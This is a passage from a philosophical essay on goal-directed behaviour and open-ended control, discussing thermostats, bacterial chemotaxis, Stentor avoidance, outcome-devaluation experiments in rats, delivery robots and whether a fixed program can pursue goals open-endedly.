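| The two are independent apart from any balance that the system itself creates | The marble meets it, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance |
| The causal link between the two is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum meets it |

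For the last case, Bedau describes a pendulum hanging from a balloon on a rubber band. Its steel bob swings above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the band's temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody would think these additions give the pendulum a goal.

Bedau concludes that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it lacks value, in that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anyone or anything. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it to balance, the marble's behaviour would contribute to a goal, even though the marble moved exactly as before. Bedau's account explains the animal well, but other cases are harder. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 point that a weapon might persistently pursue victims its designer never meant it to harm. Such a weapon might benefit nobody and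 still seem to be pursuing its victims.

Another response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. Tugby sees little wrong with this, since Braithwaite and Nagel already allowed for degrees, and a homing missile copes with far more disturbances than a marble does. Bedau objects that nearly every process would then have a goal, and that a broken system would count as directed towards whatever state its fault led to. Allowing for degrees helps with the first objection but not the second. A thermostat with a jammed valve might reliably hold a room at 90°F, but most people would say it was failing to do its job.

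MacKay's point about energy is a better reason to exclude the marble. The push that sends it up the side of the bowl also supplies the energy for it to roll back. In the 1943 classification its behaviour is therefore passive, so the question of purpose does not arise. (Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have used a looser standard in 1950, when they accepted a magnetic compass as goal-directed.) Bedau's elaborate pendulum has an outside power supply, but nothing in it measures the bob's position and adjusts the magnet accordingly. If an engineer added a sensor and a circuit to do that, the pendulum would resemble a thermostat, and it would be less odd to say it had a goal. But requiring a separate energy supply and feedback only separates controllers from other stable systems, and a closed-ended controller easily meets both requirements.

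### Goals that nobody reaches

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades, but it did not exist. Their search was goal-directed, and they changed their methods when one failed, but no set of conditions would have led them to Vulcan, so in Braithwaite's terms V was empty. They also had no feedback from the goal, because a planet that did not exist could not send back any signal to correct their search.

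The philosopher Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that feedback need not come from the target itself, because a system can compare its situation with an internal representation of the target. This works for the astronomers, who had an idea of where Vulcan should be and could compare it with what they saw through their telescopes. Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, but Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. He also argues that representing something that does not exist seems to require intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about things, and that intentionality may itself involve goals. Adams's reply therefore explains the search for Vulcan, but it no longer defines goals by behaviour alone.

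A system can have a goal and fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light but turns too sharply. It overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further the other way. They compared it with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills.

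A simple model shows how little may separate success from failure. Let eₙ be the machine's error in degrees after n corrections to its course, and suppose that at each correction it turns by g times the error. Then

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − g)eₙ

An error of 10° shrinks to 2° and then to 0.4° when g = 0.8, but becomes −12°, then 14.4°, then about −17.3° when g = 2.2. Both machines follow the same kind of rule and steer by the same light, but only the first would have a goal under a definition based on reaching it.

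The 1943 definition seems to handle this better, because the error controls both machines. But Rosenblueth and colleagues say that badly damped feedback becomes positive at some frequencies of oscillation. Since they count only negative feedback as teleological, a strict reader could conclude that the second machine stops having a goal when it starts to miss its target.

The usual repair is to define persistence and plasticity by what the system would do in other circumstances. A missile that chased a decoy had the ship as its target, because it would have hit the ship without the decoy. That seems right, and engineers could check it by firing another missile of the same type. This definition is less helpful for the machine with g = 2.2, which misses after any initial error unless someone changes the machine itself. To see that the light is its goal, one has to look at what its steering responds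 to as well as where it goes.

Behaviour that fails to reach its goal can also be consistent with several goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. An observer cannot tell from the cat's behaviour alone whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. Other cats' habits would help the observer to guess, but a definition of goal-directed behaviour has to identify what makes the mouse this cat's goal.

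### A bacterium that returns to its set-point

Even a very simple controller can show impressive persistence. When food suddenly becomes more plentiful around *E. coli*, the cell tumbles less often. If the concentration stays at the new level, the cell returns almost exactly to its old rate. Yi, Huang, Simon and Doyle (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, attributed this to integral feedback. An integral controller adds up its past errors and keeps adjusting until the error is zero. The cruise control in the textbook example responded only to the present error, so it settled slightly below the speed the driver set.

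The following is a simplified version of the model. Let A be the activity of the cell's receptors, which raises the rate of tumbling. Food reduces A by an amount s. Small chemical tags called methyl groups increase it by an amount m:

A = m − s

One enzyme adds tags at a constant rate r. Another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate bA. The level of tagging therefore changes at the rate

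dm/dt = r − bA

At a constant food concentration, tagging stops changing only when A = r/b. This set-point does not depend on s. If A is below r/b, the cell gains tags until activity recovers, and if A is above r/b, it loses them.

Suppose r is 1 unit per second and b is 0.1 per second. The set-point is then 10. The cell starts without food, so s = 0 and m = 10. Now food arrives and s jumps to 6. The activity falls at once from 10 to 4, and afterwards it follows

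A(t) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1t)

where t is the time in seconds. It reaches about 7.8 after ten seconds and 9.7 after thirty, and after a minute it is within 0.02 of the set-point. By then m has risen almost to 16, which cancels the effect of the food. If s had jumped to 3 or 9 instead, the activity would still have returned to 10.

The activity recovers fully only if the disturbance is constant. If s keeps rising by 0.2 units per second, the activity settles at (1 − 0.2)/0.1 = 8. This shortfall makes the cell tumble less while it swims up a gradient.

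Experiments support the model's prediction that recovery does not require finely tuned amounts of the enzymes. Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, greatly altered the amounts of some of the proteins. The bacteria still returned almost exactly to the tumbling rate they had before the stimulus, although that rate and their recovery time both changed. Similarly, changing r in the equations moves the set-point but does not stop the activity from returning to it.

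The equations specify this controller fully, so it is closed-ended. Yet it is more persistent than the cruise control and restores its set-point after steps of many sizes. Persistence therefore cannot show that control is open-ended.

The disturbance test also picks out a surprising goal. The bacterium restores its rate of tumbling, but a biologist would more naturally say that it is looking for food. Okasha discusses a similar example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with lamps could show that they follow the light, but the benefit to them is probably avoiding predators.

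In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly metabolise. The bacterium responds to chemicals its receptors detect, whether or not they feed it.

### Several ways to avoid an irritant

Plasticity might seem closer to open-ended control, since a plastic system can use different means to the same end. One of the best single-cell examples of plasticity is *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism that attaches to a surface. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that one of these cells tried several responses in turn when he repeatedly irritated it. Later researchers failed to reproduce his results, but they used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which spends more of its time swimming.

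Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, went back to the right species. They used a fine needle to release pulses of plastic beads near the mouths of several dozen attached cells, and filmed what the cells did. They found four kinds of avoidance, which tended to occur in this order:

1. The cell bent away from the beads.
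2. It altered the beating of its cilia, which could push the beads away from its mouth.
3. It contracted towards the point where it was attached.
4. It detached itself and swam away.

Individual cells varied considerably, so the order was a tendency across the group. The researchers argued that the pattern was more than habituation, in which an organism responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. They also found that the choice between contracting and detaching was consistent with a fair coin toss.

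The cells had several ways of getting away from the beads and tended to turn to more drastic ones as the irritation went on, which is good evidence of plasticity. A cell that detaches loses its place and interrupts its feeding, so it makes sense for detachment to come last.

The cell's behaviour is weaker evidence of open-ended control. A fixed list of responses would produce much the same behaviour, provided that the cell kept some trace of recent irritation and moved down the list while the irritation continued. The apparently random choice between responses doesn't change this, because a closed-ended controller can be partly random. To find out whether the cell chooses a response *because* it will work, an experimenter would have to change which response works. For instance, she could arrange for bending to bring the cell into more beads and see whether it soon went straight to another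 response. Even if it did, the cell might only be following a slightly longer rule.

### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness but offer a different explanation of them, which they call field theory. On this view, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it, such as light, a chemical gradient or gravity. The field does not need intentions. It surrounds the thing, so it can keep guiding it after it has strayed off course.

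Their main example is a dung beetle, which rolls a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle holds a straight course over stones and through grass by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the pile. Their brains and legs were intact, but they had lost their information about direction. Babcock and McShea argue that a fixed internal program of steps would be a poor substitute for the sky, because one knock could send the beetle permanently the wrong way.

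The experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but not that the light is the source of its goal. The same sky is above the beetle before it finds dung, and something in the beetle makes it use the light to get away from the pile. Babcock and McShea agree that internal mechanisms are necessary, and say that field theory does not predict whether a given thing will behave in a goal-directed way in a field. The theory therefore explains little about why the beetle and a pebble behave so differently under the same sky.

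In field theory, the marble and a rock falling down a well are both goal-directed to a minimal degree, because gravity guides both. Babcock and McShea can accept this because they separate goal-directedness from agency. A system has agency to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it. They contrast two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current carries one out to sea. The other swims away from noisy children, and her wish for quiet directs her muscles. Both move in a goal-directed way, but only the second does so as an agent.

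Babcock and McShea suggest that such a want may be a large pattern of brain activity, with the centres that control movement nested inside it. This is speculative, but without something like it the theory cannot explain why astronomers searched for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Vulcan had no field to guide them, so whatever did must have been largely inside their heads.

Babcock and McShea's theory has the odd consequence that a bacterium has more agency when it wanders without a food gradient than when it follows one, because nothing outside is directing it, though it may also starve. They welcome this result and say that organisms do best when they give up some of their agency to their surroundings. Another odd consequence is that hurricanes have a little agency, since the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and eye wall within it. On their account, more layers of internal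 guidance generally mean more agency, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a person has far more than either.

But internal guidance can be closed-ended. A fridge contains its own thermostat, and the cold air around the sensor helps determine when the motor runs, so by the standards of field theory the fridge seems to have at least a little agency. Yet its thermostat follows a rule as complete as a house thermostat's, and adding ten more thermostats for ten more compartments would only make the rule longer.

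## The modal profile of explanations by goals

Counterfactuals can identify a missile's target even when the missile follows a decoy. They can also distinguish two ways of explaining what a system did. The set of counterfactuals that an explanation supports is its modal profile. Philosophers use "modal" for what could or must happen, as opposed to what does. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda (2025) argues that explanations by causes and explanations by goals have different modal profiles, and that biologists need both.

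### Two sets of counterfactuals

If c caused e, then without c, other things being equal, e would not have happened. For example, a bacterium tumbled because phosphorylated CheY bound to a motor, and if none had bound, the cell would have kept swimming straight. An experimenter can test such a claim by changing c, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether e changes.

An explanation by a goal has the form "S did M in order to achieve G, in circumstances C", where M is the means. According to Fulda, it supports two counterfactuals:

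1. If G had required a different action, S would have done that action instead.
2. If S had had a different goal, S would have acted differently, to suit that goal.

Both come with the proviso "other things being equal". The philosopher Scott Sehon applies the first to human action, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his *Free Will and Action Explanation*. A woman who walks to the station to catch a train would have cycled if cycling had been the only way to get there in time.

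Fulda's main example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The gazelle jumps left, so the cheetah turns left. If the gazelle had gone right or straight on, the cheetah would have done the same. An amoeba hunting paramecia, which are also single-celled, behaves in much the same way, although it follows chemicals and engulfs its prey. The mechanisms of the two hunts have very little in common, but the explanation by a goal is the same for both.

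Fulda adds that a causal explanation accounts for why something happened rather than not happening, while an explanation by a goal accounts for why the animal did one thing rather than another. The contrast is less sharp than that, because the signals from the cheetah's eyes also explain why it turned left rather than right. The two explanations differ more clearly when something blocks the usual means. If a fallen tree had prevented the left turn, someone who knew the cheetah's goal would expect it to go round the tree, while someone who knew only which signals produced the left turn would have no reason to.

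### Hypothetical necessity

Aristotle called the relation between a goal and its means "hypothetical necessity". A saw has to be hard to cut wood, so a toolmaker needs iron or something like it. The iron is necessary only on the hypothesis that there will be a saw, and nothing forces iron to become one.

In Fulda's version, M is hypothetically necessary for G if G is a goal of the system and the system can't achieve G in circumstances C without doing M. He also accepts an M that is good enough, or no worse than the alternatives. This is sensible, since two gaps in a fence may be equally close and an animal has to use one of them. But it weakens the first counterfactual, because an animal doing an M that is good enough may keep doing it after something better becomes available.

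Goals also set a standard for judging actions. A cheetah that turns right when the gazelle goes left has made a mistake, whereas a stone that rolls left has not. Fulda therefore describes goals as *requiring* their means, and mechanisms as *causing* their effects.

However, a goal can require an action that the system does not take. A lost walker may need to turn north and still turn south. The inference from "G requires M" to "S does M" also needs the premise that S tends to do what its goals require. Much of the disagreement about explanations by goals concerns this premise.

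Walsh (2012), in *Mechanism and purpose*, argued that such a tendency can play the same part in an explanation as a mechanism does. On his account, every scientific explanation needs an invariance relation and an elucidating description that makes the relation intelligible. Walsh (2013), in *Varieties of Invariance*, describes invariance as a robust counterfactual relation, meaning roughly that one thing would go on varying with another across a range of conditions. In a mechanistic explanation, the invariance holds between the mechanism and its effect, and the description shows how the mechanism produces the effect. In an explanation by a goal, the invariance holds between the goal and the means, and the description shows how the means helps to achieve the goal, as when turning left keeps a cheetah close behind a gazelle.

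We can explain behaviour by a goal only if we can describe how the behaviour helps to achieve the goal, and only if the behaviour would have been different had the goal required something else. Rain helps a farmer's crops to grow, and we can easily describe how, but it would have rained just as hard if the crops had needed sun, so the harvest doesn't explain the rain. Conversely, someone might notice that a moth changes course whenever a bat approaches, without seeing how the turns help it. She would have found a regularity, but she could not yet explain the turns by the goal of escape.

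Walsh concluded that the same event can have two complete explanations, one mechanistic and one by a goal, and that replacing either with the other loses something. This contradicts the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's principle that, roughly, no event has two complete and independent explanations.

### The two delivery robots

The hospital's delivery robots, one with stored routes and one that searches a map, show that identical behaviour can have explanations with different modal profiles. Suppose that doors A and B are both open, and both robots go through A as a result. The table shows what would have happened under other conditions. In the row about door C, technicians have added the door to the map and connected its sensor.

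| Change | Best route for the delivery | Stored routes | Map search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A is shut | Through B | Through B | Through B |
| Doors A and B are both shut | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| There is a door C behind door A, and it is shut | Through B | Stops at door C | Through B |
| A bucket blocks the corridor behind door A | Through B | Stops at the bucket | Stops at the bucket |
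| A faulty sensor reports that door A is shut | Through A | Through B | Through B |
| The delivery is for another ward | Shortest open route to that ward | Through A to the old ward | Shortest open route to that ward |

The faulty sensor changes both robots' routes even though the delivery does not require a change, so this counterfactual is purely causal. The first two rows fit the first of Fulda's counterfactuals, because each robot does what the delivery requires. The robot with stored routes succeeds in those cases because its programmer foresaw them. It fails when door C is shut and fails completely when the goal changes.

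The stored routes suit the goal only because the programmer chose them for it. The route that robot takes on a particular morning does not depend on the goal, whereas the map-searching robot's route does, within the limits of its map and sensors.

Even a thermostat satisfies simple versions of both counterfactuals. It would have lit the furnace if the room had been colder, and it would have kept the room warmer if the set-point had been higher. The counterfactuals also help show what its "goal" is. When the ovens behind the wall were warming the sensor, the first counterfactual was true if the goal was a certain temperature at the sensor, but false if the goal was a comfortable study.

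Open-ended control requires the first counterfactual to hold across an open range of circumstances, so success in a few chosen cases is weak evidence of it.

### Changing what a rat wants

Fulda describes two ways to test an explanation by a goal. One is to vary the circumstances while holding the goal constant, and the other is the reverse. Daniel Povinelli varied the circumstances when he turned the chimpanzees' trap tube over. Varying the goal is harder because an experimenter can't tell an animal what to want, but one could feed it first. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, notes that a fox may leave a hare alone if it isn't hungry enough or has young to look after. However, a large meal might also make a fox slower or less alert.

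Psychologists have a cleaner method, called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then made the rats ill after the rats had eaten one of the two foods, so that the rats came to dislike it. For some rats this was the earned food, and for others the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

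All the rats had been ill, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. No food came during the test, so the rats could not discover then that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine what they had learnt separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. If training had only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the two groups should have pressed equally often.

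The result supports the second counterfactual. The lever and the box were the same, but the rats pressed the lever less once they no longer wanted the food it had produced.

Longer training can change this. In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after the food had lost its value. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit.

Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, reduced the value of the food by making the rats less hungry. This alone had no detectable effect on how much they pressed the lever when no food came. The rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry, which gave them a chance to learn that the pellets were then worth less to them. In two experiments, this experience had no reliable effect on rats with extended training, but it did have an effect in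 a final experiment, where the rats had more of it. Extended training may therefore weaken the behaviour's dependence on the goal without removing it.

Devaluation also tends to have a larger effect on rats when the food has depended on the number of lever presses than when it has become available only after an interval.

An overtrained rat and a less practised one may press the same lever for the same pellets, and nobody could tell from this which would stop if the pellets lost their value. They resemble the two robots before the hospital installed door C. With overtraining, a single rat's modal profile can also change while its visible behaviour stays much the same.

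### Whether the dependence is causal

Fulda denies that the dependence of means on goals is causal. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, holds a similar view of human action. He thinks we explain people's behaviour by citing its purpose, and that these explanations are irreducibly teleological.

Outcome devaluation makes this hard to accept. Fulda's own test for causation is to change one thing, hold the background constant, and see whether something else changes. Adams and Dickinson changed the rats, presumably by altering something in their brains, and the rats pressed the lever less. By that test, whatever state made the rats want the food was an ordinary cause of their pressing.

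Many philosophers say the same about people. Walden, in a review of Sehon's *Teleological Realism*, uses the example of Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta because he wanted to find his father, Odysseus, and believed that Menelaus could help. On the causal reading, his desire and belief caused the journey, much as something causes a dam to burst. He had the desire before he left, so no future event has to act on the past.

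Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of this reading, challenged anyone who rejects it to explain what makes a reason the one a person acts on. Suppose a woman has two good reasons to walk to the station, that she will catch her train and that she needs the exercise, but she walks only because of the train. Davidson's answer was that the train is her reason because her desire to catch it caused her to walk.

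Sehon replies that if catching the train had required a taxi, she would have taken one, even though she would have got no exercise. Such counterfactuals are a good way to find out which reason she acted on. But we can still ask why this one is true of her, and the obvious answer is that her desire to catch the train was controlling what she did.

A more general argument also supports the view that reasons are causes. People very often do what they have reason to do, which would look like an enormous coincidence if their reasons did not help to cause their actions. Sehon can reply that doing what one has reason to do is part of what makes behaviour an action. That explains why we wouldn't call random movements actions, but not why human bodies so reliably produce the movements we call actions.

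In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland takes a position between the two, arguing that many everyday explanations of action are causal, but in a different sense from those of physical science. This would preserve much of what Sehon wants, because it would not necessarily follow that physics could replace everyday psychology.

The goal still matters if we accept an inner cause. A complete list of the signals in a rat's brain would not make it obvious that spoiling the earned food would reduce pressing more than spoiling the other food would. Describing one of the rat's inner states as a desire for the earned food makes this easy to predict. An explanation can therefore cite a cause and support both teleological counterfactuals, as long as it describes the cause in terms of what the animal wants. Fulda and Walsh have good grounds for saying that the two modal profiles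 differ, but the difference does not show that goals explain without causing anything.

### Agents that get the facts wrong

The woman who sets off for the 8.15 may have an old timetable. If the train now leaves at 8.05, she would have to leave ten minutes earlier to catch it, and she does not. So the first counterfactual is false of her, even though she plainly left when she did in order to catch the train. The counterfactual fails in the same way for the robot with the faulty sensor.

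One could rewrite the counterfactual in terms of belief: if she had *believed* that she needed to leave earlier, she would have. This works for people, but it brings back the inner states that Sehon wanted to do without, at least as causes. Butterfill argues in *Two kinds of purposive action* that some purposive actions happen without any awareness of reasons, while others happen because the agent is aware of them, and that the two kinds need different models of explanation. If so, the woman's belief is part of why she left, but not every purposive action needs such a belief.

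The rats complicate the second counterfactual in a similar way. The pellets were worth less to them when they were no longer hungry, but they kept pressing at the same rate until they had tasted the pellets without being hungry. So their pressing depended on the value they had learnt to expect, which could be out of date.

Another repair relies on the phrase "other things being equal". The woman would have left earlier if nothing had gone wrong, and in this case something had. But this qualification could excuse any failure. One could say that a stone would roll uphill if its goal required it to, and that something prevents it whenever it fails to. Tugby argues that the most obvious counterfactual definitions of goal-directedness either have counterexamples or become vacuous in this way.

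He compares them with attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. A fragile glass would break if dropped, but not if it were packed in foam first, and philosophers found it very hard to write a definition that allowed for every such exception. Many now treat fragility as a real property of the glass, and the counterfactual as a sign of it. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness might be the same sort of property. The woman with the old timetable would then be no more of a problem than the glass in its packaging. The proviso would still need some content, though. An engineer can say before a test that the robot's sensors must work and its map must be up to date, but can't list any such conditions under which a stone would roll uphill.

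In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that explanations by goals must allow for error. They discuss a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget noticed in infants. An adult hides a toy in one place, A, several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in another place, B, while the infant watches, but the infant reaches for A. Getting the toy required reaching for B, so the first counterfactual fails in a very simple case.

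Barandiaran and Rama still count the reaching as goal-directed because it meets three conditions. The infant starts the action in relation to a goal, adjusts it or tries another way if something interferes, and ends it sensibly, for example by recognising success, persisting or giving up. These conditions concern how an action unfolds as well as whether the infant chose the right one. This is an advantage, since an infant who pushes a cloth aside to search the wrong place is clearly looking for something.

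### Whether biology needs explanations by goals

Even if all of this is true, it might be of no use to biologists. Several biologists, including Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2021), have proposed a "biological agency perspective", which emphasises how organisms' own responses shape their development, what they pass on and the new traits that evolve. In *Biological agency* (Journal of Evolutionary Biology, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne answered that the idea adds nothing. They accept that organisms seem to pursue goals, but say that natural selection explains why they do and mechanisms explain how. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco repeated that agency is a psychological concept.

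One example is a healing wound. Biologists already explain the process by the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Someone might also say that the wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing it, but nobody can measure this goal apart from the healing, and knowing about it does not help anyone predict when healing will fail.

DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that behaviour is a poor guide to an organism's goals. Animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but death is not their goal. The males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they become ill and die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. According to DiFrisco and Gawne, counting offspring is the only workable way to decide whether this seemingly self-destructive behaviour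 is adaptive.

Fulda says that a causal explanation of a bacterium swimming towards glucose leaves out what the bacterium would have done in other conditions. DiFrisco and Gawne's most damaging reply is that biologists can include those conditions in the mechanism. *E. coli* has a group of genes that let it digest lactose. One protein responds to lactose and another to the level of glucose, and the cell switches these genes on when lactose is present and glucose is low. A model of this switch predicts what the cell will do with any combination of the two sugars, so it supports many counterfactuals about different circumstances without mentioning a goal.

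Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that hardly feed it. In those cases it would have to do something else to get food, and it does not. This is another reason to be cautious about Fulda's claim that if the usual route to glucose had failed, the bacterium would have used some other response from its repertoire, though the claim may hold for some failures.

Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. In his view, agency is a phenomenon that biologists should explain, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and not a rival to mechanistic explanations. Natural selection gave foxes their tendency to chase hares, but it does not explain which way a particular fox will turn, or why it lets one hare go and chases another. Ball's reply is reasonable, but he defends a weaker claim than Fulda does. If agency is only something that mechanisms explain, it does not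 support the idea that goals explain in a way that causes cannot.

The rat experiments answer the charge of circularity better. DiFrisco and Gawne ask for a detectable feature, other than the outcome of the behaviour, that could show what a system's goal is. Adams and Dickinson changed the value of a food and then looked for a change in pressing that they had not yet observed. Evolutionary history would not distinguish the rats that pressed less from the overtrained rats that carried on, because both groups shared it. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this, since they allow psychological explanations for animals with complex brains, but their objections to attributing goals to bacteria do not carry over to rats.

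In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) defend a more modest use of goals. Explanations by goals can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something functions. They can also leave out critical details and lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Bourrat and Barron add that goals depend on the timescale, so it is as legitimate to say a cheetah's goal is to produce offspring as to say its goal is to catch prey. This matters for the second counterfactual, because an experimenter has to decide which goal she is changing.

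### Fulda's two-stage proposal

Fulda wants to keep irreducible goals without adding anything supernatural to biology. He begins with two existing accounts of agency. The first identifies an organism's goal with keeping itself in existence, which it does through a network of parts that produce and maintain one another. Fulda objects that an animal can have the goal of eating an insect and still survive if it misses. The second describes an organism by its goals, its repertoire of responses and its affordances, the features of its surroundings that help or hinder it in reaching those goals. He thinks this account describes agency correctly but does not explain how a physical system could have it.

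He proposes using the two accounts in turn. Biologists would first identify agency by its pattern of behaviour, defining goals, repertoire and affordances in terms of each other. They would then look for the physical organisation that produces the pattern, without treating that organisation as the definition of agency.

Fulda models his account on the physics of fluids. Honey, water and milk have different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow using large-scale concepts such as viscosity and density, and can investigate the molecules separately. Similarly, a cheetah and an amoeba could share a pattern of pursuit even though their bodies work differently. Fulda accepts that there would be borderline cases, as there are with fluids.

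The comparison with viscosity is a good argument against defining agency by a particular mechanism, but a weaker one for non-causal explanation, because viscosity is itself a cause. Honey pours slowly because it is viscous, and this explanation is useful even to someone who knows nothing about honey's molecules. Goals might explain behaviour in the same way, as large-scale causes.

Physicists can also measure viscosity without knowing what a fluid is made of, for example by timing a sinking ball. Similarly, experimenters can use outcome devaluation to test a rat's goals without knowing the mechanism behind its behaviour. Fulda says the bacterium would have swum in a different pattern if its goal had been different, but he does not describe an experiment that changes the goal without changing the chemicals around the cell.

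## Whether a fixed program can be an open-ended controller

Many of the counterfactuals that an explanation by a goal requires are true of the delivery robot that searches a map. But the robot runs a program, and the program settles what it would do in every case. That suggests an argument against calling any such robot an open-ended controller:

1. A deterministic program fixes an output for every combination of input and internal state.
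2. Control by a fixed input–output relation is closed-ended.
3. Therefore, no deterministic program is an open-ended controller.

Giving the robot a memory, or letting it learn, does not get round the argument. Let x be the program's input at some moment and s its internal state. The program computes an output f(x, s) and a new state g(x, s). If it starts in a known state, the inputs it has received so far settle which state it is in now, so there is a function F for which

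nth output = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

When technicians add door C to the map, they only give the program another input. In this sense, the programmer fixed the robot's response to door C before anyone thought of installing the door.

If determinism is true, the argument applies to people too, and their input–output relation might even be finite. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines covering someone's sense organs with a device that rounds off every signal. He argues that if the rounding were fine enough, it would make no difference to her brain or her behaviour, and only a finite number of signal sequences could reach her in a given time. In case human physiology doesn't work this way, he also imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains grids of black and white dots. Nobody would take such eyes as a reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent. So a nurse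 could have a finite input–output relation and still run her ward well, yet the argument would imply that her control of it was closed-ended.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

A relation between a controller's inputs and outputs can be "fixed" in three senses. The relation may exist, whether or not anyone knows what it is. Someone may state it and use it to explain what the controller did. Or a designer may have listed the cases in advance and decided what the controller should do in each. The two premises depend on different senses of "fixed".

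| "Fixed" means that | Premise 1 (about programs) | Premise 2 (about closed-ended control) |
|---|---|---|
| The relation exists | True | Unsupported, and would cover people if determinism is true |
| An explanation states the relation | Does not follow from determinism | True by Winning's definition |
| Someone listed the cases in advance | False of many programs | Plausible, because the designer did the selecting |

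Determinism guarantees only that the relation exists, but Winning's definition of closed-ended control also requires that the control work in a "well-understood, predictable way". His conclusion is about what a mechanistic explanation may rely on. The argument therefore works only if "fixed" means different things in different premises.

A defender of the argument could cite Winning's claim that no well-defined input–output relation can capture open-ended control. Taken literally, this claim supports the argument, since one could in principle capture any relation that exists. But Winning also allows closed-ended controllers to be partly random, so on the literal reading, even a system whose responses merely have stable probabilities would be closed-ended. That would probably include the nurse, and the distinction would no longer separate her from a thermostat.

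It makes more sense to ask whether one can state the relation without mentioning the goal. The obvious statement of the map-searching robot's relation, that it takes the shortest open route to the ward, mentions the goal. One can leave the goal out by describing the search instead. The program adds up corridor lengths, discards any route with a shut door, compares two totals, keeps the smaller, and so on. Each step is closed-ended. Together, the steps supply the mechanistic details that Winning requires of any mechanistic explanation that includes guidance by goals. An open-ended controller can therefore consist entirely of closed-ended parts.

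Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A policy is the rule an artificial system uses to turn observations into actions. Foster's example of execution is a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages other software on a group of computers. When that software departs from its desired state, the operator applies corrections that a developer chose beforehand. By contrast, an agent built on a large language model can take a goal in ordinary language and construct a course of action that nobody listed. Foster accepts that the model is a fixed function while it is in use, so he too distinguishes whether a relation exists from whether anyone has listed its cases.

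Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures to policies with adjustable settings, then planners, and finally open-ended generators. The map-searching robot is a planner, because its designer supplied the map and the possible moves and left it to find the route. Newer agents also have to work out which observations matter and what a tool will do. The planner fails when it meets a cleaner's bucket that is not on the map. A more general system might recognise the bucket as an obstacle and go round it, even though nobody had included buckets in its model of the building.

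### Counting the cases

If each door can be open or shut, a complete table for n doors has 2ⁿ rows. Ten doors need 1,024 rows, which a programmer writing one row per second would finish in about 17 minutes. Thirty doors need about 1.07 billion rows, which would take her 34 years. The route-searching program stays the same length as doors are added, although its map gains one entry for each new door and the robot may need longer to search it.

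The number of rows a table would need explains why designers use search, but a program's length can't define open-ended control. The textbook cruise control is closed-ended even though its one line of arithmetic covers infinitely many speeds and gradients. A closed-ended rule doesn't always need a complete table, either. If thirty corridors ran side by side with one door each, the programmer could rank them by length and tell the robot to take the first open one. The list would have only 31 lines, including one for the path outside. It would work as well as the search until someone moved the ward or joined two of the corridors.

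Whether a fixed program is an open-ended controller depends on how it covers its cases. The ranked list contains the results of comparisons the programmer made, while the search makes the comparisons itself and can make new ones for a new map or destination without being reprogrammed.

### The digger wasp

The idea that a fixed program must be rigid comes partly from the story of the digger wasp *Sphex*, which supposedly inspects her burrow again every time an experimenter moves her cricket. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is a mindless routine. Dennett used the story for about thirty years, sometimes to describe the fear that humans might be sphexish too.

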